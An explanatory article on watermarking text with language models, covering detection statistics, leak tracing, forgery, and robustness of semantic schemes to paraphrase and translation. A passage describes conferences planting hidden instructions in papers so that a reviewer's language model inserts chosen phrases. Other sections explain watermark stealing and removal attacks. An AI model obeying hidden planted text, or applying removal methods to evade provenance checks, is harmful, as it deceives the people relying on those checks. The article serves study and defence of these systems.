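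The reason is that WaterMax has the paraphraser write several unmarked drafts of each short piece and keeps the draft with the most green tokens. Every draft consists of words that a language model would naturally choose. In the drafts it keeps, the natural choice is therefore green more than half the time, and any other model with similar word probabilities will predict the same green words. A green list avoids this by pushing the paraphraser away from its natural choice at each token, in a way that a model without the key would not predict.

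In 2026, one of the main uses for rewriting existing texts is to detect whether a model was trained on them. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) has a language model rephrase a collection so that certain pairs of words appear together more often than usual. The owner later sends the suspect model a fixed set of prompts and counts those pairs in its answers. The paper compares this with STAMP, a 2025 method in which the owner publishes one rewritten version, keeps others private, and checks whether the published one is more predictable to the model than the rest. Meta's *Text Seal*, a free toolkit that includes the code of Fernandez and colleagues, applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. The benchmark's writers can mark the questions before publication and later test whether a model was trained on them, in which case its score means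 little. Sander and colleagues report that the mark in their chatbot scheme also carries over when someone trains a new model on the chatbot's answers.

These tests work only for texts that were marked before anyone collected them, so a newspaper can't use them on an archive that a company copied unmarked. If unmarked originals stay online next to the marked versions, a model may learn from the originals instead and show no trace of the mark. A positive result also doesn't show whether the company took the text from the publisher's website or from a pirate copy on another site.

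### Who approves the rewrite

Fernandez and colleagues told their models to rewrite the text while "strictly preserving its original meaning, style, and structure". Their small model didn't always do this. Besides losing the pun on gravy and grave, it changed the fire in Scrooge's room. Dickens calls it "a very low fire indeed; nothing on such a bitter night". In the marked version the flames burn "with a fierce intensity", yet in the next sentence Scrooge still has to huddle over them to feel any warmth. The similarity score for this passage was 0.925. A person has to read the result, because an automatic check with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted it.

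Where possible, the author should check the rewrite. An editor can catch a contradiction, such as a fire described as both low and fierce, but may not know that an analyst wrote "could" instead of "may" on purpose. Checking one rewrite of a 5,000-word report against the original takes perhaps an hour. Tracing leaks among a thousand subscribers would require a separate rewrite for each, or five million words in all. At 250 words a minute, the reading alone would take the author more than 300 hours.

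The publisher can avoid this by using the model only to suggest alternatives. The model rewrites ten paragraphs of the report, and the author corrects and approves the new versions. Each subscriber then gets a different combination of original and rewritten paragraphs. This again gives 1,024 copies, but the author has to read only ten extra paragraphs. On average, half of the ten remain in the author's own words. The two versions of a paragraph also differ in many places, so the publisher should be able to tell which one a copy contains even after someone has changed a few words. The author has to make sure that no paragraph depends on the exact wording of another, and the publisher has to keep both versions of each.

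If the publisher relies on a keyed mark in the wording instead, the author's corrections weaken it. In the schemes that Fernandez and colleagues tested, the keyed value of each token depends on the two tokens before it, so correcting one token can spoil the evidence from three. Thirty scattered corrections in a 200-token passage could affect up to 90 tokens. The publisher should therefore measure the p-value after the author has finished.

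Whether the result is still the author's text depends on what readers expect from the byline. Few people care who chose the words in a product description. Lau and colleagues doubt that their method suits works whose value lies in their style or form, such as poems. Wording also matters in a signed column, because a critic who quotes a sentence from it will hold the columnist responsible for every word. The rewrite is comparable to heavy copy-editing if the columnist has read and accepted the new sentences, but if the publisher runs the program after delivery without the columnist's approval, the byline is misleading even when the similarity score is high. A detector for AI writing may also flag the column, and it would be correct about the wording.

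Anyone can have a model rewrite someone else's article with their own key, and the mark will then identify the person who had it rewritten, not the author. Authors should therefore keep a dated copy of their original text.

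## Reading the mark, tracing copies and avoiding false accusations

A publisher who finds a suspicious article online will want to know whether it carries the mark and, if so, whose copy it came from. Identifying the recipient of the copy usually takes more text than detecting the mark, and a mistake does more harm because it wrongly implicates a particular person.

### Counting green tokens

If a green-list scheme splits the vocabulary evenly, each token of an unmarked text should be as likely to be green as a tossed coin is to land heads. When K of N tokens are green, the p-value is the chance of at least K heads in N tosses:

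p = (C(N, K) + C(N, K + 1) + … + C(N, N)) / 2^N,

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to pick K tokens out of N. For the earlier example of 65 green tokens out of 100, this gives about 0.0018, or one in 570. The same share of green tokens is much weaker or stronger evidence at other lengths.

| Tokens | Green tokens | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 200 | 130 | 0.000013 |
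| 400 | 260 | 0.000000001 |

An unmarked text of 100 tokens has 50 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 is three standard deviations above the average. A 400-token text with the same share of green tokens has 260, which is six standard deviations above the average of 200, because the surplus is four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles.

With 65 per cent green tokens, it takes about 250 tokens to bring the p-value down to one in a million. A text of 20 tokens could reach that level only if every token were green, which happens about once in 5,500 texts with a mark of this strength. A single sentence is therefore too short to judge, and a high p-value doesn't show that it is unmarked.

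Gumbel-max requires a different count because its keyed numbers lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Fernandez and colleagues add up −ln(1 − r) for every token in the text, where r is the token's keyed number. "Overcast", whose number is 0.9, contributes 2.3. In unmarked text, the average contribution is 1 and the total follows a gamma distribution, which gives the p-value.

### Where the formula goes wrong

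The coin-toss formula assumes that every token is a separate toss. Suppose the colour of a token depends on the two tokens before it, and a contract of 100 tokens uses "terms and conditions" 20 times. "Conditions" is then green all 20 times or red all 20 times. If the key makes it green, only 45 of the other 80 tokens have to be green to reach a total of 65, which has a chance of about 16 per cent. Since half of all keys make it green, the true chance of a false alarm is about 8 per cent, compared with the 0.18 per cent given by the formula.

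*Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general flaw in the standard analysis and groups the dependent tokens together before testing. A simpler fix is to score each combination of a token and its context only once. The contract then has 46 green tokens out of 81 and an unremarkable p-value of about 0.13.

Even without repeats, some word sequences are more common than others in ordinary language, and a fixed key may colour more of the common ones green. Fernandez and colleagues give an example in which the green share of unmarked text rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. In an article of 700 tokens, that adds three or four green tokens, too few to notice. In a book of 100,000 tokens, it adds 500, which is more than three standard deviations, and a typical unmarked book would get a p-value of about 0.0008.

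Fernandez and colleagues therefore tested 50 candidate keys for each combination of tokenizer and marking scheme, running each key on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters. The p-values of unmarked texts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, for example. They kept the key whose p-values came closest to this even spread. They then compared the predicted false positive rates with the actual ones on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

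Checking the test on Wikipedia probably matters more than the choice of key. The average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.029 to 0.044, and averaging over 100 texts would produce about 0.029 by chance even if every key were perfect. But 1.5 million documents are too few to confirm very small false alarm rates. At a threshold of one in a million, we would expect only one or two false alarms, so a p-value of one in a billion still depends on the formula. A publisher of contracts should also run the test on its own unmarked contracts, because they contain more repetition than an encyclopedia.

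### From a p-value to a probability

The probability that a text is unmarked depends partly on how common marked texts are, so a p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that this probability is one in a thousand. Suppose a school authority screens a million documents with a detector that finds 90 per cent of the marked ones and wrongly flags one in a thousand unmarked ones.

| Marked documents in the million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
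|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. With a threshold of one in a million, each row would have about one false flag, but the detector would miss many shorter marked texts. A publisher that has already found its own paragraphs on a pirate site is in a much better position than the school authority, because the match is itself evidence.

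### Putting a name to a copy

The simplest way to trace 10,000 recipients is to mark each copy with its own key and test a leaked text against all of them. If each test has a false positive rate of one in a million, the chance that an unmarked text points to at least one innocent person is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 1 per cent.

If each user has a separate key with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, an unmarked text tested against 10,000 users' keys would match about ten of them. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, reject separate keys because ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users, too many to test one by one. With that many users, even a false positive rate of one in a million per key would match an unmarked text to about 180 people.

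A payload avoids the long search. Numbering ten thousand recipients takes 14 bits before any error correction, since 13 bits give only 8,192 numbers and 14 give 16,384. Cohen and colleagues show how to build a payload out of zero-bit marks. For 14 bits they use 28 keys, one for 0 and one for 1 at each position. The model marks the text with the 14 keys that match the user's number, and reading the number takes only 28 tests. A short passage is still enough to show that the model wrote it, but identifying the user takes a longer one.

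A decoder that picks the likelier value for each bit always produces a number, even from an unmarked text. With 14 bits and 10,000 recipients, a random number belongs to a recipient 61 per cent of the time. The publisher must first establish that the text is marked, or use longer numbers and leave most of them unassigned.

Li and colleagues work out how little text could, in principle, be enough to identify the user whose key marked it. Suppose each user's key fully determines what the model writes, and that the text is unedited. The chance that an innocent user's key would have produced exactly this text is then the same as the chance that the unmarked model would have written it. With 10,000 users, naming someone only when that probability is below one in a million keeps the risk of naming an innocent person below 1 per cent. At 2 bits of entropy per token, about ten tokens are enough.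 However, the decoder has to know the model's probabilities, and Li and colleagues leave the case of edited texts open.

They also prove that, for marks that slightly bias every token, some texts are long enough to show that a machine wrote them but too short to identify the user it wrote them for. A court that has accepted proof of the mark therefore can't assume that the user can be identified too.

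### Correcting errors in the payload

The simplest error-correcting code repeats each bit five times and takes a majority vote. PURA, a 2026 scheme by Guo and colleagues, uses a more efficient method. It assigns each possible next word an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the word's probability. In the earlier weather example, "grey" gets the interval from 0 to 0.5, "overcast" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "windy" from 0.8 to 1.

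1. The key and the preceding words give a random-looking point on the line, say 0.15.
2. To send a 0, the program moves the point by 0.25 to 0.40 and writes "grey". To send a 1, it moves the point by 0.75 to 0.90 and writes "windy". A point that passes 1 continues from 0.
3. The reader computes the same starting point and asks which move fits the word in the text better.
4. The reader adds up this evidence for each bit over the whole text.

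The moved point is as random as the starting point, so each word keeps its probability. Where one word is almost certain, as after "Principia", both moves land on the same word, so PURA sends no bits there. Reading the mark requires the model's probabilities, but a smaller model from the same family is enough. Guo and colleagues marked texts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and read the marks with a 3-billion-parameter one in about 0.05 seconds per text.

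To correct errors, PURA splits a 36-bit payload into four blocks of nine bits and adds a check bit to each so that the number of ones is even. If the program reading the mark finds an odd number, at least one bit must be wrong, and it flips the bit with the weakest evidence. Two errors in a block leave the number even, so they go undetected. The table compares schemes at 36 bits in 200 tokens.

| Scheme | Whole payload recovered | Keeps the model's probabilities |
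|---|---|---|
| PURA | 91.7% | Yes |
| RS-BH | 81.4% | No |
| BiMark | 28.9% | Yes |
| StealthInk | 0.5% | Yes |

PURA reads 99.02 per cent of individual bits correctly and recovers all 36 bits in 91.7 per cent of texts. If the errors were independent, it would recover all 36 in only 70 per cent of texts, so the errors must be concentrated in a few texts. The 8.3 per cent of texts that fail average about four wrong bits each.

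A publisher might want to trace those texts by accepting the recipient number closest to the decoded one. Suppose 10,000 recipients have random 36-bit numbers, and somebody runs the decoder on an unmarked text, which also yields a random number.

| Wrong bits allowed | Chance that an unmarked text points to a recipient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 6.9 million |
| 1 | 1 in 186,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,300 |
| 4 | 1 in 103 |

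Each wrong bit that the publisher allows in a match makes a false accusation more likely. Match rate and bit accuracy are measured only on marked texts, so anyone who buys a tracing system should also ask how often it links an unmarked text to a person.

### When recipients compare copies

If two subscribers to the market report compare their copies, they will find that about five of the ten places differ. By choosing either wording at each of those five places, they can make 2^5 = 32 versions, 30 of which match neither of their copies. Almost all of those 30 point to an innocent person, because a thousand of the 1,024 possible numbers belong to subscribers.

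Fingerprinting codes are designed to trace a leak even when several recipients combine their copies. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a film distributor that marks each scene of its review copies, and a group of reviewers who splice together scenes from several copies. The code guarantees that the distributor can identify at least one member of the group, provided the group is no larger than the code was designed for. It can't guarantee identifying more than one, because the group may leak one member's copy unchanged.

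The protection takes a lot of text. Imagine that each recipient has a random wording at each of n places, and that c colluders pick one of their wordings at random at each place. The mixture agrees with an innocent recipient's copy at half of the places, and with a colluder's at a share of

1/2 + 1/(2c).

The colluder's surplus is thus n/(2c) places, and the standard deviation from chance is √n/2. The surplus is therefore √n/c standard deviations, so n must grow with the square of c for the same chance of detection. To have even odds of catching a given colluder at a false positive rate of one in a million, the publisher needs about 90 places against two colluders, 560 against five and 2,260 against ten. At one or two places per sentence, 2,260 places require a book-length text.

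Colluders can also do better than picking wordings at random. If three of them always choose the wording that only one of them has, the mixture matches each of their copies at only half of the places, as often as it would match an innocent person's copy. Tardos codes, named after Gábor Tardos, counter such tricks by making one wording rare at some places, so that colluders often see no difference there. *ZK-Trace* (2026) gives their length as proportional to c² × log(N/ε), where c is the number of colluders, N the number of recipients and ε the accepted risk of a false accusation. At a risk of 1 per cent, the code becomes only two thirds longer when the number of recipients rises from 10,000 to 100 million, but 25 times as long when the number of colluders rises from two to ten.

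Short excerpts are hard to trace even when nobody colludes. *Attestream* (2026) simulates a document with 400 places where either of two wordings keeps the meaning, flips some of them to imitate a paraphrase, and names the recipient whose version matches best. If a fifth of the places flip, the leaker's version should match at about 320 places and an innocent recipient's at about 200, so the leaker is easy to identify. But if the leak contains only 40 of the places, the leaker's version should match at about 32, and among 10,000 innocent recipients, about one would match at least as many. In *Attestream*'s simulations, accuracy likewise rises with the amount leaked.

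### A genuine mark on a changed text

Suppose a chatbot's answer about a medicine has 260 green tokens out of 400 and says that the medicine is not safe during pregnancy. Somebody then deletes the word "not". If each token's colour depends on the two tokens before it, the deletion affects the evidence from at most three tokens, and the p-value stays below one in 100 million. The text now gives dangerous advice but still carries the company's mark. Any mark that survives editing has this weakness, because it can show where most of the words came from but not whether the meaning is intact.

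A forger may also try to put the mark on a new text. Guo and colleagues describe an attack called Watermark Stealing, in which the forger sends a marked model many prompts, works out roughly which tokens are green, and then writes with those tokens. The attack depends on a lasting bias towards certain tokens, so it doesn't work on schemes that keep the model's probabilities.

Most schemes guarantee only what cryptographers call soundness, which means that somebody who writes without any connection to the key is very unlikely to trigger the detector. Lin and colleagues point out that a forger has such a connection through the marked texts and perhaps the detector. They propose a stronger requirement, unforgeability, which means that even somebody who can query the marked model and the detector can't feasibly produce a text that passes as marked but differs greatly from all the model's answers.

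The scheme hides a signature in each block, and that signature must stay valid after small edits to the previous block. The scheme works in three steps.

1. The program computes a hash of the block, a short code that allows a later comparison. From the hash and another block, anyone can tell whether the two blocks differ in only a few bits.
2. It signs the hash with an ordinary digital signature.
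3. The detector checks the signature and then compares the hash with the block in front of it.

A forger can't sign a new hash without the secret key, and can't find a very different block that fits an old hash. The comparison also shows which bits have changed, so the detector can restore the original block. If someone replaced "unsafe" with "safe" in the advice on the medicine, the text might still pass, but the detector could show what the model had written. Lin and colleagues call this recoverability, and suggest that a teacher could use it to see what a student copied and judge whether that was allowed.

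A successful check guarantees that every block except the last is close to the original, so a forger can change the end of a text more than the rest. The scheme also measures closeness in bits, not in meaning, so a human still has to read the recovered text.

Unforgeability also protects honest writers. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then writes a substantially different text has some connection to the key, so the soundness guarantee doesn't cover that text. Lin and colleagues add that, as marked text spreads, even people who write everything themselves may pick up some of its patterns.

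In leak tracing, the most likely forger is the publisher, which has every subscriber's version and could post subscriber 517's copy itself, then blame that subscriber. *Attestream* has each recipient sign for the copy on delivery. The signature proves that the recipient had the copy, but not that nobody else did, since the publisher has the same text and someone may have broken into the subscriber's account.

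### Accusations in practice

In 2026, the conference ICML used marked wording to accuse reviewers of using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put an instruction in every paper they sent to reviewers. The instruction was hidden from people reading the PDF, but told a language model to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. They found the phrases in 795 reviews, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted, including papers with co-authors.

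This test is much safer than a count of green tokens. If an honest review contains five phrases from the list, the chance that they include the chosen pair is about one in 1.4 billion. The organisers estimate the chance of even one false flag among all reviews under the no-AI policy at one in 10,000. According to an abstract on the method for the Peer Review Congress, the test needs no assumptions about how people write. The organisers draw the pair at random, so it doesn't matter if some phrases are popular.

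Someone still read every flagged review, because a reviewer who found the instruction and complained about it might quote both phrases. The organisers took the phrases to show only that a reviewer had used a language model for some part of the review, which broke the agreement. They made no claim about the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review.

NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later that year with far more ordinary wording. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes "The claims of the paper" as one of the phrases. Many human reviewers must write that, so on its own it is hardly evidence. The hidden text also cast suspicion on authors who had not planted it. The computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the instruction,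 and changed his mind only when he found one in a second paper. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), a third conference, ICLR, refused to rely solely on software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text. It asked for further evidence, such as invented claims in the review.

Organisations that trace leaks through wording seldom publish the details, and the best-known attempt, the "I am" and "I'm" emails at Tesla, failed. A better-documented case involves a voter list. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that the agency adds features to each copy of the list that identify its recipient. In April 2026 the agency reported that a group called the Centurion Project had used the copy issued to the Republican Party of Alberta. Elections Alberta obtained a court injunction within three days of receiving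 credible information about the list. The added features could identify the party but not everyone who had handled the list since. The court ordered both organisations to name every person they had given it to.

### Readers, sources and accused writers

Cohen and colleagues motivate tracing with the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. Recognising its messages as machine-written helps little, because the victims don't check and the scammer can move to another platform. If the text carried a number identifying the user, the company could close the account or help the police. But the same number would identify someone who used the chatbot to draft an anonymous complaint about an employer or a leaflet against a government. Guo and colleagues list the requesting user and the time of generation among what a payload could record. A mark that shows only which company's model wrote a text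 is enough to label it as machine-written without identifying the user.

An employer's canary trap, in which each employee receives a slightly different document, works the same way against an employee who sells trade secrets and one who reports a safety violation. The Intercept warns that a message sent to a group address can still be a trap, since a company could remove all members but one, send that person a unique version, and repeat this for each employee. The trap can also use a fact instead of wording, such as a planned feature that only one suspect has heard about, and paraphrasing does not remove that fact.

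A publisher can reasonably trace copies of a report if the subscribers know about the tracing and the worst outcome is a cancelled contract. Covert marking of internal documents is much harder to defend, because the people it exposes may be the only ones who can reveal wrongdoing. In either case, the accuser should set the threshold before running the test, look for other evidence, and let an expert for the accused repeat the test. Repeating it requires the key, so a publisher should use a different key for each document. Otherwise, disclosing the key in one court case would reveal the marks in all the publisher's other documents.

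Journalists can protect a source by comparing several recipients' copies, by not quoting the document, or by not mentioning it at all. But readers can't check a document they never see, and The Intercept notes that asking a second employee to confirm a story may expose the first.

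## Testing whether the mark survives editing

A subscriber who leaks a market report may post three paragraphs of it, surround them with commentary, or publish the whole report in German. Each change damages some marks and leaves others intact, so calling a mark robust means little without saying which changes it must survive. The publisher should list the changes it expects, set the detection threshold before testing, and then record for each edited text whether the mark is still readable and whether the text is still valuable enough to leak.

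### A test plan by type of change

| Change | Marks that should survive | Marks likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Marks repeated throughout the text | A payload stored only once |
| Mixing with other text | Marks whose detector searches for marked passages | Marks that get one score for the whole document |
| Reordering sentences | Marks that score words or sentences separately and add up the results | Marks in which one sentence determines how to read the next |
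| Scattered word changes | Marks with several copies of each bit, or one value per sentence | Marks whose decoder counts positions |
| Paraphrase, sentence by sentence | Marks in what each sentence means | Marks in the choice of words |
| Paraphrase of whole paragraphs | Marks in meaning that don't depend on the order or boundaries of sentences | Marks in words, grammar or sentence order |
| Translation | Marks in meaning, if the detector can compare meanings across languages | Marks in the English wording |
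| Summary | Marks in facts that the summary keeps | Nearly everything else |

In a green-list scheme where a token's colour depends on the two tokens before it, moving a sentence can change the colours of only the first two tokens after each new join. Translation does far more damage. If the choice between "firms" and "companies" encodes a bit, a German translator may erase it by translating both as "Unternehmen", even though the translation is perfect.

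A scheme can do very well against one edit in the table and badly against another. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, compared several schemes at a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in a hundred. SWordStamp's mark was still detectable in more than 90 per cent of texts after stray punctuation had created empty "sentences" at four fifths of the sentence boundaries, but in only 15 to 28 per cent after four fifths of the real sentences had been deleted. The mark from a variant of Gumma and colleagues' own scheme was detectable in 70 to 75 per cent of texts in the punctuation test and 79 to 84 per cent in the deletion test.

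The publisher also has to put unmarked texts through the same changes. In these tests an older scheme, SimMark, seemed to become easier to detect as more unmarked text was mixed in, and its detection rate reached almost 100 per cent when four fifths of the document was unmarked. Its detector scores pairs of neighbouring sentences, and the added sentences create more pairs, so an unmarked document lengthened in the same way would presumably score high too.

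Every survival figure should be reported with a fidelity figure for the edited texts. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tried to remove three language-model watermarks with automatic edits while a program checked the text's quality. The mark disappeared in 26.1 per cent of cases, but after people had reviewed the results, only 10.5 per cent counted as successful removals. About three in five of the apparent failures were therefore texts spoiled by the editing. A mark has failed only if it is unreadable and the text is still within D₂, the most damage a thief would accept. A bilingual reader has to judge this for a translation. An excerpt is within D₂ if it still contains the forecast that people would pay for.

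### Why a harmless change is available to both sides

A thief can make any harmless change of wording that an editor can, and a thief who doesn't know which words carry the mark can reword all of them. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, complain that people often call watermarks tamper-resistant without defining the term. With their colleagues, they defined it and proved that no watermark can meet that definition.

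*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without a significant loss of quality. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if three conditions hold.

- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt.
- **Small changes.** The attacker can make small random changes, and at least some fixed share of them keep the quality.
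- **Mixing.** Such changes connect the acceptable answers with one another, and a long enough series of them ends at a text that no longer depends on where the series began.

If all three hold, then after enough changes the text is a random draw from the good answers to the prompt, and the odds of each answer depend only on the kind of changes made, not on the key. A usable detector must flag very few texts unrelated to its key, so it must let this text pass too. The argument doesn't depend on how the mark works, and Zhang and colleagues show that keeping the detector secret doesn't help.

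The proof also limits how long this takes. The number of changes is at most proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε)).

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the effect of the starting point fades, π_min is the probability of the rarest acceptable text, and ε is how far the result may be from a truly random draw. The first factor is 10 when g is 0.9 and 10,000 when g is 0.9999. The theorem doesn't give a value for g, and nobody can compute it for real texts because there are too many of them.

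### What the impossibility result leaves open

The proof requires the final text to be as good as the original, but not to mean the same thing. A student who needs a decent essay on the French Revolution won't mind if the argument changes, but a pirate site that sells the market report needs the same forecast and figures. Far fewer texts are then acceptable, and somebody would have to show that a series of small edits can still turn one into another. That seems likely for plain prose. But readers want the exact words of a poem, a statute or a signed column, so almost any change lowers its value, and the thief has very few acceptable versions to choose from.

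The result also doesn't apply to people who never try to remove the mark, such as someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form or forwards a report to a friend. Others may find that the text isn't worth the effort of careful editing. In slides from 2025, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues contrast strong watermarks with weak ones, which only have to withstand certain kinds of change. Boaz Barak, one of the team, said in a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, that weak watermarks can still be useful for several purposes.

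Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the conditions hold in practice. To test the mixing condition, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to a thousand times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the edits had removed all trace of the original answer, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the original in the rest.

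This shows that the edited texts keep traces of their origin, but those traces need not include the mark. If one article is about a climate summit in Geneva and the other is about one in Nairobi, anyone can match a rewritten version to its source, even if no marked words remain. Complete mixing is enough to remove a mark, but a mark can also be removed without it.

Their evidence on judging quality is more relevant to what an attacker can do. They collected 795 human verdicts on edited texts and compared them with those of automatic judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained on such verdicts, scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected edits. Such a judge's errors accumulate over a long series of changes, which explains why so many of the "successful" texts were spoiled. This finding is from May 2025, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted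 that their conditions would become easier to meet as models improved, so the 10.5 per cent is best read as a measurement of one generation of tools.

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an attack is only interesting if the attacker's own model is much weaker than the one that wrote the text. Otherwise the attacker could ignore the marked answer and write a fresh one. A student with an equally good unmarked chatbot, for example, has no reason to remove the mark. But an attacker with an equally good model still couldn't write a replacement for the market report, because no other model has the analyst's data.

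### Putting the mark in what a sentence means

Rewording can destroy a mark carried by word choice. SemStamp (2023) therefore puts the mark in sentence embeddings, which are close together for sentences with similar meanings and so should change little when a sentence is reworded.

We can picture a sentence's embedding as an arrow from the centre of a ball. The key determines a few planes through the centre. The sentence's code has one digit for each plane, which is 1 if the arrow is on one side and 0 if it is on the other. Three planes therefore divide the ball into eight regions, each with its own code. The code of the previous sentence determines which regions are permitted for the next one, and the language model redrafts that sentence until it falls in a permitted region. To detect the mark, a program recomputes the codes and counts how many sentences fall in permitted regions.

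A paraphrase usually stays in the same region as the original because its embedding hardly moves. If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.95, the angle between them is 18 degrees. A random plane separates them with a probability of 18/180, or 10 per cent, so all three digits of the code stay the same 73 per cent of the time. But the detector also needs the right code for the previous sentence, and both codes are intact only about 53 per cent of the time.

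Splitting or merging sentences does more harm. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sports report in which one sentence covers what Ruiz, Hanks and Ceballos each did in a game. A paraphraser gave Ruiz a sentence of his own. Neither of the two new sentences is likely to fit, and the sentence after them is checked against the wrong regions. Most of the paraphrases Li and colleagues examined had a different number of sentences from the original. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unmarked texts, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91 to 22 per cent when GPT-3.5 paraphrased whole texts.

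### Three schemes for rewritten paragraphs

AliMark replaces the link between neighbouring sentences with one long secret string of bits. For each sentence, the model writes 64 drafts and uses one that best matches the next eight bits of the string. The detector lines up the bits it finds in the text with the secret string, applying a penalty of eight points for a missing or extra sentence and one point for a wrong bit. It also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, in case that restores the original sentences. After GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the texts, AliMark detected 67 per cent of them, compared with 22 per cent for SemStamp.

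*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, May 2026) presents SAMark, a watermark that doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. For each answer, the program randomly picks one side of each of two secret planes, and every sentence in the answer has to be on the chosen sides. The program gives priority to drafts far from the planes because paraphrasing is less likely to move them across. The detector has no record of the chosen sides, but it can compute where most of the sentences are.

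SemField, from October 2026, has one secret direction ω. The detector adds up the embeddings x₁, x₂ and so on of all sentences, scales the sum A to length 1, and measures how far it points along ω:

Z = ω · A / ‖A‖, with A = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T.

The model writes 64 drafts of each sentence, and the program picks the one that raises Z most. Reordering whole sentences doesn't change Z, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. Repeating a sentence doesn't help, because the scaling cancels it out. If the key is random and unrelated to the text, Z follows a normal distribution, so a score of 3 has a p-value of about 0.0013.

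As with a green list, a fixed key can make this p-value misleading. Texts on the same subject have similar embeddings and therefore similar scores, so if ω points towards football, many unmarked football reports may be wrongly flagged as marked. Gumma and colleagues needed a threshold of about 2.56, rather than the formula's 2.33, to keep false alarms to 1 per cent.

They also ran the fullest comparison, with 500 news texts for each of three small models. The table shows the share of marked texts detected for one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The polarity-locked version of SemField chooses between ω and its opposite after the first sentence. The perplexity figures are for the marked texts before editing. The human-written texts had a perplexity of about 9.7.

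| Scheme | Unedited | Sentences paraphrased | Paragraphs paraphrased | Complete rewrite | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.6% | 80.4% | 45.4% | 10.6% | 10.9 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 59.2% | 19.2% | 11.2% | 9.7 |
| SemStamp | 98.2% | 72.4% | 31.0% | 8.8% | 8.5 |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 80.6% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 19.0 |
| SAMark | 86.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 60.2% | 8.5 |
| SemField | 97.2% | 93.0% | 87.6% | 71.4% | 8.6 |
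| SemField, polarity-locked | 99.6% | 94.6% | 85.8% | 76.0% | 8.8 |

A complete rewrite makes the token marks and SemStamp's marks nearly undetectable. With the schemes that ignore sentence order, most of the marks detected before the rewrite are still detected afterward. This is progress on a problem that, according to Huo and colleagues, researchers had long considered intractable.

But the table doesn't show the fidelity of the edited texts, because Gumma and colleagues measured quality only before the attacks. The rewriting model was instructed to keep the meaning, but Kaliutau suggests in a review that such rewrites often shift it. Some of the texts in which SemField lost its mark may therefore no longer have had the same meaning as the originals. The rewriting model also had 27 billion parameters, while the models that wrote the texts had fewer than two billion, so an attacker with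 that model could have written better texts from scratch.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Huo and colleagues detected PMark, another sentence-level scheme from 2026, in 49 per cent of rewritten texts, Li and colleagues in 26 per cent and Gumma and colleagues in 14 per cent. All three tests used web texts and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but the models and rewriting tools differed. SAMark's detection rate was 73 to 90 per cent in its developers' hardest paraphrase test and 60 to 67 per cent in the SemField comparison. A publisher should give more weight to the ranking within one study than to any single number, and repeat the test on its own texts.

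The quality figures conflict too. Li and colleagues found that AliMark hardly affected perplexity, but its perplexity in the table, 19.0, is about twice that of any scheme near it. For SAMark, Huo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare marked and unmarked continuations of web texts in pairs. With one model, it rated the marked text better 82 per cent of the time and the unmarked text better 5 per cent of the time. When the same judge ranked the outputs of all the schemes together, it placed the marked texts below the unmarked ones in three of four settings, including this one. At least one of these measures doesn't capture quality, and human readers would have to determine which.

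### Detecting a mark in a translation

Huo and colleagues also translated marked English texts into another language and back, and SAMark still detected 82 to 88 per cent of them. A text that stays translated, such as a leaked German edition, is a harder test. The clearest results on this are in Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*.

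Their scheme, DEW, works token by token like a green list, but words with similar meanings get a similar bias. It uses one embedding for the last few tokens and another for each candidate token. The key scrambles both and turns them into arrows c and t of length 1 in a space with n dimensions. The program then adds

λ × tanh(γ × √n × (t · c))

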